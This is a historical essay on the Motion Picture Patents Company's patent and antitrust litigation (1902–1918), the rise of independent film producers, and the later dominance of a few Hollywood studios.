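By the time the Trust sued, the law had begun to limit the conditions patent owners could impose on buyers. In 1913 the Supreme Court held in *Bauer v. O'Donnell* that a patent owner could not use a notice to fix the resale price of an article it had already sold. In October 1914 Congress passed the Clayton Act. Section 3 banned selling or leasing goods, patented or unpatented, on condition that the customer not use a competitor's goods, where the effect might be to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Congress had the film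 business in mind. *The Law of the Motion Picture Industry* (Rogers, 1916) quotes at length a House committee report that listed the Trust's distributor, General Film, with the shoe-machinery and tobacco companies as examples of firms whose exclusive contracts shut out rivals.

The dispute concerned one projector and two films. The Prague Amusement Company leased the theatre, with its projector, in November 1914. Universal, which Laemmle headed, made the films after the film patent had expired. In January 1915 the Trust sent warning letters to the theatre's owner and to Universal's exchange. The theatre showed the films on 18 March, and the Trust sued the same day.

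The Trust lost in all three courts, for somewhat different reasons. The trial judge held that the notice could not restrict a machine the buyer had fully paid for. On 15 June 1916 the Second Circuit agreed and added that the restriction violated the Clayton Act. Judge Augustus Hand wrote for that court that the Trust's patents gave it a monopoly of projectors. If those projectors could show only the Trust's films, he reasoned, the Trust would also have a complete monopoly of the film business, even though its film patent had expired.

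On 9 April 1917 the Supreme Court affirmed the result on patent law alone, in an opinion by Justice Clarke. The patent statute gives an inventor the exclusive right to use the invention described in the patent's claims, and the Latham claims described a mechanism for feeding film, not the film itself. Clarke held that the exclusive right to use a machine does not include a right to require others to use it only with certain materials. He also rejected the clause that bound users to any further terms the Trust set, because a company that could change its charges at will could ruin anyone who depended on its projectors.

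Supporters of tie-ins replied that a patent owner who may refuse to let anyone use the invention may also allow its use on conditions, since this leaves the public no worse off. A federal appeals court had accepted this reasoning in an 1896 case about button-fastening machines, and such restrictions then spread widely. Clarke answered that the argument confused patent rights with contract rights. Patent law lets an owner sue strangers for infringement, but only to protect the invention as claimed. Any further conditions have to come from a contract, and contracts are subject to the general law.

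The Trust's side also claimed that the public benefited, because theatres got the projectors at close to cost and the patent owner made its profit on supplies. Clarke thought this made matters worse, because the profit came from goods the patent did not cover. He also did not think the Trust had been underpaid. He estimated that it had already collected over $200,000 in royalties for someone else's improvement to the way projectors handled film.

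Justice Holmes dissented, joined by Justices McKenna and Van Devanter. He began from a premise Clarke had tried to avoid, that a patentee has as much property in a machine as any other owner and may keep the invention wholly out of use, whatever the motive. Holmes thought the power to attach conditions followed from this. He also argued that justice required the court to keep the rule, because courts had treated such conditions as valid for at least fifteen years and people had arranged their property accordingly.

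The point about reliance has some force, because the Trust signed the Precision licence just after the Supreme Court approved a similar restriction. Holmes's main argument is harder to accept here, because a patentee who withholds a projector deprives theatres of that machine, while one who sells the only workable projector with a restriction can also keep other companies' films off the screen.

The court's membership had also changed. The *A.B. Dick* majority had consisted of Holmes, McKenna, Van Devanter and Lurton, who had died in 1914. Chief Justice White, who had dissented in 1912, was now in the majority, and the court expressly overruled *A.B. Dick*.

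The ruling freed projector users from the Trust's choice of films, but it left the Latham patent in force. The Trust could still license manufacturers and collect a royalty on each new machine. Clarke also declined to say how far a patent owner might restrict a buyer by contract rather than by a notice on the machine.

### The antitrust judgment

None of the patent rulings required the Trust's members to supply anyone. William Fox's exchange sued for an order requiring Biograph to keep supplying it with films, and Learned Hand ruled in Fox's favor on 12 July 1912. Hand accepted that a manufacturer may normally refuse any customer, but he did not think ten manufacturers could use that freedom together to carry out an illegal plan to ruin distributors. The resulting preliminary injunction required Biograph to keep selling to Fox.

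The Second Circuit reversed it. Judge Lacombe assumed for the sake of argument that Fox could prove everything he alleged and deserved some remedy, but held that a court could not compel Biograph to sell to him, because Biograph had never contracted to keep supplying him. Rogers thought Hand had the better argument, since Lacombe's view let companies reach an unlawful goal by individually refusing to deal. But the reversal stood, and it showed that a distributor could expect little from a private suit for supply.

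The government brought its own case in August 1912. On 1 October 1915, Judge Oliver Dickinson of the federal trial court in Philadelphia found that the Trust's members had combined to restrain trade and had monopolised part of it, in breach of the Sherman Act.

The Trust's members argued, among other things, that film-making was an art and not a trade, so antitrust law did not apply to it. Dickinson answered that films were articles of trade whatever art went into them. The members' main defence rested on their patents. He accepted that a patent owner could refuse to sell, sell on lawful terms, and sue infringers, but not that it could use the patent to drive rivals out of the field. He found that the Trust had gone far beyond protecting its inventions, citing its takeover of the exchanges and its royalties on projectors that theatres already owned.

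The claim that the Trust had done the industry good did not help its defense either. Dickinson assumed that the members had meant well, improved the business and earned a reasonable profit, but he held that none of this mattered if the arrangement unduly restrained trade. Historians can therefore credit the Trust with bringing order to a chaotic business and improving service without disagreeing with the judgment.

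### What the decree ordered, and when

Dickinson's opinion settled liability. The U.S. District Court issued its orders to the members almost four months later, in the decree *United States of America v. Motion Picture Patents Company*, dated 24 January 1916. The decree declared illegal both the licences and the contracts that had brought the patents together. It barred the members from continuing the combination or forming another like it, but they could still sue one another for money owed from past dealings. The court dismissed the case against one defendant, the Melies Manufacturing Company.

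The decree left the patents intact and in their owners' hands. It did not require the owners to license anyone, nor did it order the sale of General Film's exchanges. The court broke up the Trust only in the sense that it forbade the members to act together. That week, Motion Picture News' *Rumors of General's Impending Dissolution Scouted* (1916) reported a similar view in the trade, that General Film would carry on because the government had objected to the relations between the companies and not to their existence. The article reads like a defence of General Film, but the decree supports it on this point.

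The order was not to take effect until 24 February 1916, and the parties could appear in Philadelphia that day to ask for an appeal. Under the eleventh paragraph, an appeal taken "without delay" would suspend the decree until the appeal ended.

The suspension almost certainly took effect, though the evidence is indirect. The defendants appealed. In *United States v. Motion Picture Patents Co*, Dickinson (1916) ruled on how they should prepare the trial record for the Supreme Court and allowed them to use the printed volumes of testimony. By June 1916 the Second Circuit had referred in the *Universal* case to the appeal from his decree. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cases Disposed of Without Consideration by the Court* (1918) lists the appeal as dismissed on 3 June 1918 by agreement between the parties. If the defendants appealed promptly, as these documents suggest, the decree's own terms automatically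 suspended the order, which then had no binding force for more than two years after it was supposed to begin.

### The end of the Latham patent

While the appeal was pending, the Trust lost its last major patent. It had sued the Calehuff Supply Company over claim 7, the Latham claim at issue in *Universal*. Courts had twice resolved Latham cases without ruling on whether the patent was valid. Calehuff admitted infringement and argued only that Latham had invented nothing, so this time the court had to rule on validity.

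Dickinson, the judge who had decided the antitrust suit, also heard *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Calehuff Supply Co* (1918). He was unusually open about his doubts, acknowledging that the Patent Office had examined the application carefully, that every projector in use contained the combination, and that his first impression had favoured the Trust. He changed his mind after separating out what earlier inventors had contributed. The Trust conceded that the loop was old. The Patent Office had credited Armat with making the pause on each picture longer than the movement to the next. The toothed wheels and perforated film came from Edison.

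Dickinson then considered what would have happened if Edison had added a loop, which he had as much right to use as Latham did, to his own machine. The result would have been Latham's machine, and it would make no sense to call Edison an infringer for using his own mechanism. Dickinson concluded in January 1918 that choosing and assembling the known parts had taken a mechanic's skill but no invention.

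The appeals court in Philadelphia agreed later that year in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Calehuff Supply Co* (Woolley, 1918). Armat and the French inventor Joly had already combined a continuous feed, a loop and a stop-and-go movement past the lens. Their movement gripped the film by friction. In Woolley's view, Latham had only replaced that movement with Edison's toothed wheel, which did the same work in both machines, so the change was not an invention. He acknowledged that the mechanism was used everywhere and was a commercial success, but ruled that this did not make it patentable.

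The patent was due to expire in August 1919, so it had been in force for more than fifteen of its seventeen years when a court held its key claim invalid.

The official entry does not record why the antitrust appeal ended that June. By then the film and camera patents had expired, the Supreme Court had rejected the projector tie-in, and Dickinson had voided the Latham claim. Even if the members had won the appeal completely, they would have had little left to enforce together.

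### Conflicting dates

The sources disagree on several dates. Rogers, lecturing a year after the antitrust decision, placed it in November 1915, but according to the decree, the court filed its opinion on 1 October. The Edison Papers catalogue lists *Legal Decision* (Dickinson, 1915) under 29 November. This may be a later document in the same case, perhaps about the form of the decree, and it could be what Rogers had in mind.

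Writers date the end of the Trust to 1915, 1916 or 1918, the years of the opinion, the decree and the dismissal of the appeal.

A misprint in the *Chicago Film Exchange* opinion could cause more confusion. The opinion dates the grant of Edison's original patent to 31 August 1891, but the correct year is 1897. A patent granted in 1891 would have expired in August 1908, before the Trust was formed.

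The main rulings and orders, including the earlier ones that shaped them, were these:

| Date | Court | Decision | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1902 | Second Circuit | Edison's broad camera claims and a film claim invalid | Edison could seek narrower reissues |
| March 1907 | Second Circuit | Three camera claims valid; Biograph's camera outside them | Patent covered most other cameras |
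| 8 May 1911 | Second Circuit | No preliminary injunctions against Yankee and Atlas | Trust could seek a new reissue |
| 23 December 1911 | Washington trial court | Claim to perforated film valid | Reversed in December 1912 |
| 11 March 1912 | U.S. Supreme Court | *A.B. Dick*: tie-ins by notice valid | Overruled in 1917 |
| 12 July 1912 | New York federal trial court | Biograph must keep supplying Fox | Reversed on appeal |
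| 10 August 1912 | Second Circuit | Latham patent does not cover cameras | Patent on projectors |
| 2 December 1912 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Claim to perforated film void | Trust could sue elsewhere |
| 1914 | New York federal trial court | *Laemmle*: camera reissue valid and infringed | Patent expired 31 August 1914 |
| 1 October 1915 | Philadelphia federal trial court | Trust violated the Sherman Act | All patents |
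| 24 January 1916 | Philadelphia federal trial court | Decree against the Trust's agreements | Lawful licences and royalties; decree probably stayed |
| 15 June 1916 | Second Circuit | *Universal*: projector tie-in void | Latham patent |
| 9 April 1917 | U.S. Supreme Court | *Universal* affirmed; *A.B. Dick* overruled | Latham patent |
| 1918 | Philadelphia trial and appeals courts | Latham claim 7 invalid | The patent's other claims, until August 1919 |
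| 3 June 1918 | U.S. Supreme Court | Antitrust appeal dismissed by agreement | The 1916 decree |

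## Did the court rulings let the independents in?

The court rulings did little to let the independents in. By June 1910, before any court had given them much help, the independents had a steady supply of film stock and served about three theatres in ten. There is a stronger case that the courts protected these gains from May 1911, because the Trust was by then winning injunctions against one producer after another.

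### What the independents had, and when

According to Bowser's *General Flimco and the Pushcart Peddlers*, Great Northern was the only producer of any strength outside the Trust at the start of 1909. By November an independent exchange could get seven American-made reels a week and had to fill the rest of its programme with imports.

By June 1910 the independents were releasing 21 reels a week, 41 per cent of the total, and serving an estimated 3,000 theatres, 30 per cent of the total. The licensed companies were releasing 30 reels a week and serving about 7,000 theatres. A village storefront counts the same as a large city house in these figures, so the independents' share of the money may have been smaller.

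The total of 21 reels was enough to fill the week of a theatre that changed its programme daily, so such a theatre could now drop the Trust's films altogether. At first, two rival groups of independents each controlled part of the supply, and neither had enough for the larger exchanges. They solved this by turning the Motion Picture Distributing and Sales Company, which Laemmle and two allies had started in April 1910, into a cooperative that served all the producers.

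A release list in Moving Picture News (1911) shows about 25 independent releases a week in January 1911, under 17 brand names. Early that year the Sales Company advertised in Moving Picture World (1911) that its total sales had doubled twice since June. Some of that growth probably came from producers who joined during that period. The company also claimed to have split the country's business evenly with the Trust in 1910, which Bowser considers an exaggeration.

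The table shows how many months passed between each gain and the later rulings.

| Gain | Injunctions reversed, May 1911 | Latham patent held not to cover cameras, Aug. 1912 | Film claim void, Dec. 1912 | Antitrust ruling, Oct. 1915 | Projector tie-in void, Apr. 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady Lumière stock, Sept. 1909 | 20 | 35 | 39 | 73 | 91 |
| 41% of reels, 30% of theatres, June 1910 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 64 | 82 |
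| Kodak free to sell to independents, Feb. 1911 | 3 | 18 | 22 | 56 | 74 |

By the end of 1912 the independents were releasing more than half of all American-made titles. The licensed companies kept a slight lead in total titles only because they also released foreign films. This count treats every title alike, however many copies sold. It also comes after several rulings that helped the independents, so it cannot show whether the courts mattered. The figures for June 1910 and January 1911 are better evidence because they come before every ruling in the table.

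### Film stock

Early in 1909 some independents bought Kodak film under the counter or hijacked Kodak's overseas shipments. Both methods were expensive and unreliable. By September 1909 Jules Brulatour, the American agent for Lumière's photographic goods, had signed up the independent producers and could supply them with film regularly. *In the District Court of the United States* (1914), part of the record of the government's antitrust case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, includes his testimony that he had sold none of Lumière's film before the Trust began. The Trust had created a market for a French competitor by shutting the independents out of Kodak's stock.

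Lumière's film had to pass through customs, so its price depended partly on the tariff. Most of the licensed companies wanted higher duties on imports. J. J. Murdock, a vaudeville magnate turned film importer, spent the summer of 1909 in Washington fighting the Aldrich tariff bill, and won. His victory in Congress helped the independents' film supply more than any court ruling did that year.

A 14 February 1911 amendment to Kodak's contract with the Trust (*Petitioner's Exhibit No. 135* in the antitrust case) allowed Kodak to sell its film to independents, who rushed to buy it. Champion, a New Jersey producer, announced that it would use nothing else, and a reviewer noticed that IMP's pictures had become sharper.

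The amendment did not put independents on quite the same terms as licensees. Its price clause, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's 1913 volume of the record, gave licensees a 5 per cent discount from June 1911. Unlicensed American producers had to pay at least half a cent a foot more than the licensees' discounted price. At the contract's maximum price of three cents for unperforated film, the sums were:

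- **Licensee:** 2.85 cents to Kodak, plus a royalty of up to 0.5 cents to the Trust, for a total of up to 3.35 cents.
- **Independent:** at least 3.35 cents, all of it to Kodak.

A small licensee and an independent could therefore pay the same. The largest licensees, whose royalty was only about a third of a cent, paid roughly 3.18 cents, so an independent had the small handicap of paying about 5 per cent more than they did. Photoplay's *The Romantic History of the Motion Picture* (1924) gives this difference.

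Two other terms favoured the licensees. Under *Gov't Ex. 135, Agt. Edison & Eastman Kodak Cos*, if Kodak ran short of film, each licensee could claim the same share of Kodak's output as in the previous year, so a shortage would have hit new customers hardest. Under the amendment, film sold to independents carried no licence to make motion pictures, so they still risked being sued.

Kodak had a commercial reason to make the change, since it earned half a cent a foot more from an independent than from a licensee. Photoplay reports that Brulatour promised George Eastman the independents would take a million feet a week. At the maximum price, that would have brought Kodak $33,500 a week, $5,000 of it from the surcharge. The promise was ambitious but not absurd, because 25 one-reel releases a week would use a million feet if each sold 40 prints. Photoplay's serial is a popular history written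 13 years later and full of reconstructed dialogue, so its account of the negotiations calls for some caution. Still, its main explanation fits the contract and the independents' output.

Lumière's sales to the independents also help explain the timing. When the independents had no other supplier, Kodak's refusal to sell to them hurt them badly and lost Kodak little. Once they were buying French film, Kodak was giving up a growing market without keeping anyone out of production.

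The competition in film stock did not last. Brulatour became Kodak's sales agent, and Vintoz's *What Kind of a Fellow Is — Brulatour?* (1918) describes American producers as helpless without the film he sold them. According to Time, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission later found that Kodak had an absolute monopoly of negative film and a nearly complete one of positive film. Producers could get film after 1911 because one dominant company was willing to sell it to them.

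### Cameras

Independents had no comparable substitute for the Edison-type camera, and most seem to have secretly used infringing ones. Their best-known cover was the Bianchi camera, which fell outside Edison's patent because it moved the film continuously instead of stopping it for each picture. The Columbia Phonograph Company issued licences for it, in imitation of the Trust.

The Bianchi camera took poor pictures. When Moving Picture World heard rumours about it in April 1910, a writer inspected the cameras at two independent studios, Powers and Thanhouser. He watched each studio make and project a test film and concluded that the camera worked well. But the cameraman Arthur Miller later recalled that its pictures jumped all over the screen. Bowser thinks that studios displayed their Bianchis and filmed with other cameras.

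In *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Yankee Film Co*, the Trust's detectives had seen inside a camera only twice, briefly, when its covering cloth slipped. The judge considered this enough, with other evidence, for a preliminary finding that Yankee used a type of Gaumont camera that another court had found to infringe in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Champion Film Co*. He thought it suspicious that Yankee had not simply shown that its film moved continuously.

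Even an injunction did not necessarily stop a company. Charles Baumann testified in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that his New York Motion Picture Company began in 1909 with $10,000 in capital and one release a week. The Trust sued it that year over its camera, and the company consented to an injunction. By January 1911 it was supplying five releases a week, two under its own Bison brand and three from Italian producers. Baumann's second firm, Carlton Laboratories, put out two subjects a week from July 1910 despite facing its own camera suit. By the time he testified, the New York company was releasing six reels a week, and a successor with a similar name had $1 million in capital. The Trust's lawyers called Baumann as their witness because thriving rivals helped their defence against the monopoly charge. They therefore had a reason to choose a successful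 company, but that doesn't make his testimony false.

Low costs made it easier to defy the patents. According to *A history of the movies* (1931), a producer in those years risked only a few hundred dollars on a picture that failed to sell. K was therefore small in the entry condition R > K + L, and a company with few sunk costs could close and reopen under another name. Mark Dintenfass worked with Cameraphone, took over what was left of it as Actophone, and then started Champion in July 1910. The Trust's lawyers pursued him the whole time.

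The Trust also had no control over skilled workers. IMP hired Florence Lawrence away from Biograph in 1909 and Mary Pickford in 1910. That autumn the new American Film Company took three directors, a scenario writer, seven actors and many technicians from Essanay in Chicago. An independent could therefore hire a working studio staff within weeks, without a licence.

### Theatres that ignored the rules

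Some exhibitors got around the Trust's ban on independent films almost at once. According to trade gossip in 1909, some projectionists collected three licensed reels, swapped one at an independent exchange and swapped it back the next morning. The story may have come from Laemmle, who had good reason to make the Trust look foolish.

Later evidence is stronger. By March 1911 exhibitors in Boston had stopped renewing their licences but were still getting licensed films. In 1911 and again in 1912, the Trust tightened its rules on returning used prints, finally requiring exchanges to return the exact titles they had taken. Bowser reads this as a sign that licensed prints were reaching independent theatres. In a later chapter, *The Lid Comes Off*, she notes that a *Moving Picture World* columnist described mixed programmes as fairly common in October 1913.

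The exchanges had a reason to overlook violations of the Trust's rules, since a theatre they punished could now turn to an independent supplier. *A history of the movies* describes exchange owners evading those rules even before General Film bought them out. In Los Angeles in 1911, the independents refused to adopt General Film's limits on programme length and used the extra reels to win customers from licensed theatres.

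The Trust kept more control over the best theatres. Marvin testified in January 1913 that it was still enforcing the ban on unlicensed films, and Fox testified the next month that 95 per cent of the large theatres in Greater New York held its licence. An exhibitor in Athens, Georgia, complained that independent service would mean "stories without plots". So independents could reach thousands of screens by 1910, but many of the most profitable ones remained closed to them.

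### The companies that failed

A list of survivors makes entry look easier than it was. Bowser names four producers at work by the autumn of 1909 that lasted long enough to have an influence: Horsley, Powers, IMP and the New York Motion Picture Company. She also names 13 others from that year that soon folded, including Phoenix, Pantograph and the Western Multiscope Company of Salt Lake City. That is a survival rate of 24 per cent (four out of 17). The true rate was probably lower, since she doubts that her list is complete.

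The Trust's lawsuits were only part of the reason. Bowser describes the founders as exchange men and get-rich-quick schemers whom the Trust then harassed. Some firms hardly existed as separate businesses. In June 1910, two supposedly different companies, Electragraff and Dandy, announced the same film, *A Message from the East*. Exchange owners benefited from seeming to have many suppliers, so counting company names overstates the number of real producers.

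Producers kept failing after the legal threat had faded. *Corporate Organization* reports that of the dozens of producers listed in a trade paper at the start of 1915, only a handful were still around three years later. The camera patent had expired by 1915, so it can't explain those failures.

### The move to California

In a popular version of the story, independents fled to California to escape the Trust's lawyers and stayed near the Mexican border in case they had to run. Some of this is plausible, since detectives from New York would have found it harder to inspect cameras on the other side of the country, and Baumann's company did set up its studio in Los Angeles.

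But Trust members went to Los Angeles too. Biograph spent its winters there, Photoplay notes, and by the end of 1914 the group it sent each year numbered 125 people, including seven directors. Biograph had no need to escape enforcement of its own patents. Kinemacolor, which made films in colour, moved to Hollywood because its process took twice the usual number of pictures a second and so needed bright sunshine.

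The dates also count against the legend. Most of the companies behind the growth of 1909 and 1910 worked within easy reach of the Trust's lawyers. Powers was in Mount Vernon and Thanhouser in New Rochelle, both close to New York City, and Horsley filmed in Bayonne, New Jersey. Moving Picture World joked in March 1910 about a producer who specialised in Western scenes shot in the woods of New Jersey. The independents had 41 per cent of the reels without depending on California, though filming there may have helped some companies avoid detection.

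### Features, expiry and the war

Longer films, the end of the patents and the First World War all help explain why the Trust's members declined, but they came too late to explain much about how the independents got in.

The Trust was slow to adapt to features, films of several reels that theatres promoted individually. General Film limited how many it released and how much a producer could earn from them. Pathé quietly set up an outside company, Eclectic, which imported Pathé's twelve-reel *Les Misérables* in April 1913. Biograph would not let D. W. Griffith make the features he wanted, and he left that October. Jacques Berst of Pathé testified a month later that over the previous year special features had become the licensed companies' main new competition.

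The independents' cooperative, the Sales Company, also handled longer films badly. In 1912 the New York Motion Picture Company complained that the cooperative had found no more than 14 buyers among the exchanges for its two-reel Westerns. The producer began selling exclusive territories instead, raised the price from ten to fifteen cents a foot and sold 50 prints. For a film of about 2,000 feet, that would have raised revenue from $2,800 to $15,000. Quarrels over how to distribute such films helped break up the Sales Company that spring. The independents gained an advantage because they could leave a failing arrangement and try another, while the licensed producers were tied to General Film.

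The film and camera patents expired in August 1914, more than four years after the independents had reached 3,000 theatres. The approaching date may still have encouraged investment, since a company planning a studio in 1912 knew the camera patent would last only two more years.

War in Europe began that same August. In *Exporting Entertainment*, the film historian Kristin Thompson dates American producers' systematic push into foreign markets to 1909, soon after the Trust formed. Edison, Lubin and Vitagraph had come to rely on foreign sales, and Kleine was building a large studio in Italy. Bowser thinks the loss of European business may have been among the strongest reasons some licensed companies collapsed. It also hurt Mutual, a large independent group, but the newer feature companies had less foreign business to lose.

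### The best case for the courts

Bowser gives the courts the most credit. She says the Trust's persecution of independents ended with the August 1912 ruling that the Latham patent did not cover cameras. In her view, producers could then use the best cameras openly, compete on equal terms and expand with confidence.

The timing of the rulings fits some of the independents' investment. Mutual owned about 30 exchanges by the end of 1912 and had 50 distribution offices by 1914. Universal began making features of four to six reels and bought a ranch in the San Fernando Valley in March 1914. These investments put much more money at risk than the few hundred dollars at stake in a one-reel film, so the companies had more reason to worry about an injunction.

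Even so, the August ruling can't explain that much. It left the Edison camera patent in force, and *The Lid Comes Off* records that the Trust was still bringing suits on the Edison patents in mid-1914. Judge Mayer upheld the camera patent that year. Mutual and Universal also formed before August 1912, chiefly because of disputes over distribution. Thanhouser, Reliance and American invested in production in 1910, when courts still readily granted injunctions.

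The appeals court's decision of May 1911 is better evidence that court rulings let the independents in. By then the independents' position was strong but largely unlawful, and the Trust was getting better at proving that it was unlawful. The decision ended the Trust's quick injunctions over cameras, and the Trust failed to regain them the following year. Baumann told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that the Trust dropped its suit against his company after an adverse appeals decision, probably this one.

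Without that decision, the Trust might have shut down some of the larger independents before its patent expired. That is hard to know, because injunctions had not stopped IMP or the New York Motion Picture Company from releasing films. The producers had also begun to share their legal risk. When the Trust started a new round of suits in August 1911, the Sales Company offered to defend any exhibitor involved.

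Older accounts also disagree about the courts. *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry* (1933) says a court dissolved General Film in 1915, although the decree did not do this. It also argues that economic forces were undermining the Trust apart from any legal action, and the dates favour that argument.

The fear of an antitrust suit may have helped Kodak and the Trust agree, before any court ruled, to let Kodak sell to the independents. Photoplay suggests that by early 1911 Kodak's exclusive contract had become legally and politically dangerous, because the independents were complaining loudly about restraint of trade. But the government did not sue until 18 months later, and Photoplay also says that Kodak's commercial reasons for selling to the independents were sufficient.

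The pressure is easier to see after the case began. In February 1913 the Trust sent Fox a third notice cancelling his exchange's licence, and the U.S. Attorney General intervened to stop it from taking effect. Around the same time, two senior executives left General Film to run an apparent competitor, the Kinetograph Company, under a licence from the Trust. Bowser suspects this may have been an attempt to avoid the charge of monopoly. General Film later absorbed the company, and when government lawyers questioned General Film's president, Kennedy, he refused to discuss it.

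Kinemacolor gained more from the suit. Its films suited large theatres such as those of the Keith vaudeville circuit, but the managers had refused to show them for fear of losing their licences. After witnesses described this in the antitrust case, the Trust licensed Kinemacolor in August 1913 and let it deal with both licensed and independent theatres, which no other licensee could do. Kinemacolor had closed its Los Angeles studio two months earlier.

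## Why did a few studios dominate film after the Trust fell?

In 1910 the Trust's members owned the only national distribution company in American film, but within about a decade most of them had stopped making pictures. Newcomers soon got past the Trust's infrastructure and developed their own, which proved much harder to compete with. By the 1920s eight companies dominated the business, none of which had been a member of the Trust. Bakker lists them as Paramount, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM), Fox, Warner Brothers, RKO, Universal, Columbia and United Artists.

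### The companies that replaced the Trust

General Film had lost its near-monopoly by early 1916, according to *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* (Bakker, 2003), and it collapsed in 1919. Edison quit production and Lubin went bankrupt. Most of the other Trust members dissolved, failed or became insignificant. Vitagraph remained profitable but small until the mid-1920s, when Warner Brothers bought it for its distribution networks. Pathé's American company also stayed profitable, but Charles Pathé expected weekly serials to become the industry's main product and spent cautiously on features. The company eventually became part of RKO.

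In July 1914, William Selig, whose company also belonged to the Trust, still called the single-reel drama "the keystone of the motion picture industry".

Many of the people who overtook the Trust's members started in theatres. Carl Laemmle, William Fox and Adolph Zukor all owned nickelodeons before they became distributors and producers. Zukor sold his fourteen theatres in 1909 and spent three years studying the business, often sitting in the front row to watch the audience's faces. In 1911 he advanced $35,000 for a film starring the French actress Sarah Bernhardt. The film grossed about $60,000, which did not cover its costs, but it convinced him that long films with famous actors had a future.

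Zukor's production company, Famous Players, released its films through a distributor called Paramount, which kept 35 per cent of the gross. Silver (2010) recounts in *Economic Effects of Vertical Disintegration* that Zukor secretly bought Paramount stock, ousted its president in June 1916 and combined Famous Players and Paramount with the Jesse L. Lasky company. The combined company, which later took the Paramount name, led the American market for the rest of the decade.

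### How features raised the cost of competing

Bakker's explanation for the dominance of a few studios starts with what audiences would pay. The Italian epic *Dante's Inferno* ran for two weeks in rented 1,000-seat theatres in New York and Boston, at a dollar a ticket. An average Trust film ran for two days in a nickelodeon with about 200 seats, at five or ten cents a ticket. By the end of 1913, theatres were paying about $45 for six days of short films and $50 for one night of a top feature.

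In 1915 Walter Irwin, who managed distribution for four of the Trust's members, calculated what a theatre could gain by spending more on films and advertising. A theatre that showed an average feature, changed daily, took in $300 a day. It paid $25 for the film and $50 for advertising, and kept $125 after all its costs. If it instead showed a heavily advertised film for a week and doubled its spending on both film and advertising, it took in $550 a day and kept $300. The extra $75 a day in spending brought in an extra $250. Irwin's business was renting films to theatres, so his figures may have been optimistic.

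Under the old flat rental fees, theatres would have kept most of that gain. Paramount's contracts gave its producers 65 per cent of the rentals that theatres paid, and it gradually persuaded large city theatres to pay a percentage of their box-office takings. Producers now earned more when a film drew a bigger crowd, so they had a reason to spend more on making it.

Spending rose quickly. Bakker gives these figures, with costs in 1913 dollars:

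| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of all new films released in the United States | 2 million feet (1910) | 20 million feet (1920) |
| Average length of a film | 700 feet (1910) | 3,000 feet (1920) |
| Average cost of a Fox feature | $13,000 (1914) | $106,000 (1927) |
| Average cost of a Cecil B. DeMille picture for Paramount | $15,000 (1913) | $128,000 (1920) |
| Fox's total spending on production | $92,000 (1914) | $4 million (1917) |

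Fox's average cost per feature rose about two and a half times between 1914 and 1917, while its total spending rose more than fortyfold. Most of the extra money therefore paid for more films, which Fox needed to supply theatres all year.

Greater length explains only part of the rise in cost per film. At the American Film Manufacturing Company, an average film had 14 shots in 1911 and over 400 in 1918. Using shots, camera set-ups and title cards as a rough gauge, Bakker estimates from only eleven films that technical spending more than quintupled, even after allowing for longer films. Stars, directors and stories also became much more expensive. In 1916, Mutual offered Charlie Chaplin $670,000 a year.

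Nearly all this spending was a sunk cost. A producer could sell the land under its studio but could not recover what it had spent on a film nobody wanted to see. A film costs about the same to make whether it draws a small audience or a large one, so companies with access to more theatres could afford to make more expensive films.

Bakker takes his theory from the economist John Sutton, who used a parameter, α, to measure how well a jump in spending pays:

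α = π / (Y × m)

Here π is the profit of the company that raises its spending, Y is the industry's total sales before the increase, and m is the company's new spending as a multiple of the previous industry average. Rearranging gives π = α × Y × m. If α and m stay the same, the company earns twice the profit in a market twice as large.

In a small market, a very expensive film cannot pay for itself. Once the market is large enough, some company risks making one, and others must match its spending or accept a smaller share of the market. Further growth then leads to more expensive films rather than more producers. The American data fit this pattern. The combined share of the four largest producers fell as the market grew, levelled off in the mid-1910s when features became standard, and then rose.

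Feature films raised both R and K in the entry condition R > K + L. Even if a court reduced L to zero, a small producer could still be unable to compete with Paramount.

### Why distribution mattered

Features also made distribution more expensive. A typical exchange cost about $12,000 to set up in 1907. By 1919, according to Bakker, a national distribution network cost between $520,000 and $780,000 a year to run, before any spending on promotion, and by 1926 the figure was about $2 million. But national networks cost less per dollar of business. In 1929 their exchanges had operating costs of 15 per cent of turnover, compared with 35 per cent for independent exchanges. The national networks handled about 95 per cent of all business that year.

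Some well-financed companies failed anyway. Triangle, founded in 1915, had its own network and three celebrated producers, including D. W. Griffith. But it spent about $30,000 a picture while Paramount spent $65,000 to $75,000, and audiences did not like its stage actors. The network cost $1.5 million a year to operate. Triangle had to sell it for $600,000 and went into receivership in early 1919.

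Balboa, in Long Beach, California, had the opposite problem. It invested $400,000 in a large studio but relied on Fox and Pathé to distribute its films. In early 1917 the two distributors could not place the films with theatres, and Balboa filed for bankruptcy with seventeen finished films in its vaults.

The decline of European producers also suggests that cost could keep companies out of the market without legal barriers. European producers supplied about half the films released in the United States between 1903 and 1910, but only about 5 per cent by the end of the First World War. The American government added no new barriers, and the duty on finished prints fell by more than 70 per cent in real terms between 1899 and 1922. Bakker argues that European companies could not raise enough money for expensive features during the war. Afterwards, national hostility, tariffs and entertainment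 taxes reduced the home market they needed to catch up.

### Block booking and theatre ownership

The big studios also made entry harder through two practices that filled theatres' schedules in advance. With block booking, a studio rented its films in bundles, so a theatre that wanted the popular ones had to take weaker ones too. With blind bidding, theatres committed to films the studio had not yet made.

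Small distributors could hardly copy them, because the eight large companies had already filled most theatres' schedules. Silver takes this explanation from a Senate document and adds that independent distributors handled less than 5 per cent of the films shown.

Bundles also had some advantages for theatres. A theatre needed many films a year, and negotiating for each one was slow. One independent owner testified that "buying one picture at a time is a killer", because it could keep him on the road five days a week. Bakker notes that a large studio could also be trusted more than a distributor that collected films from many small producers to deliver on time and at a reasonable standard.

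Studios began buying theatres in a struggle with theatre owners over which side would depend on the other. Zukor's 1916 merger alarmed theatre owners, and a group of them, First National, began producing films in response. By 1920 First National had 639 theatres. Zukor raised $10 million through a Wall Street bank in 1919 to buy his own theatres, and had 303 by August 1921.

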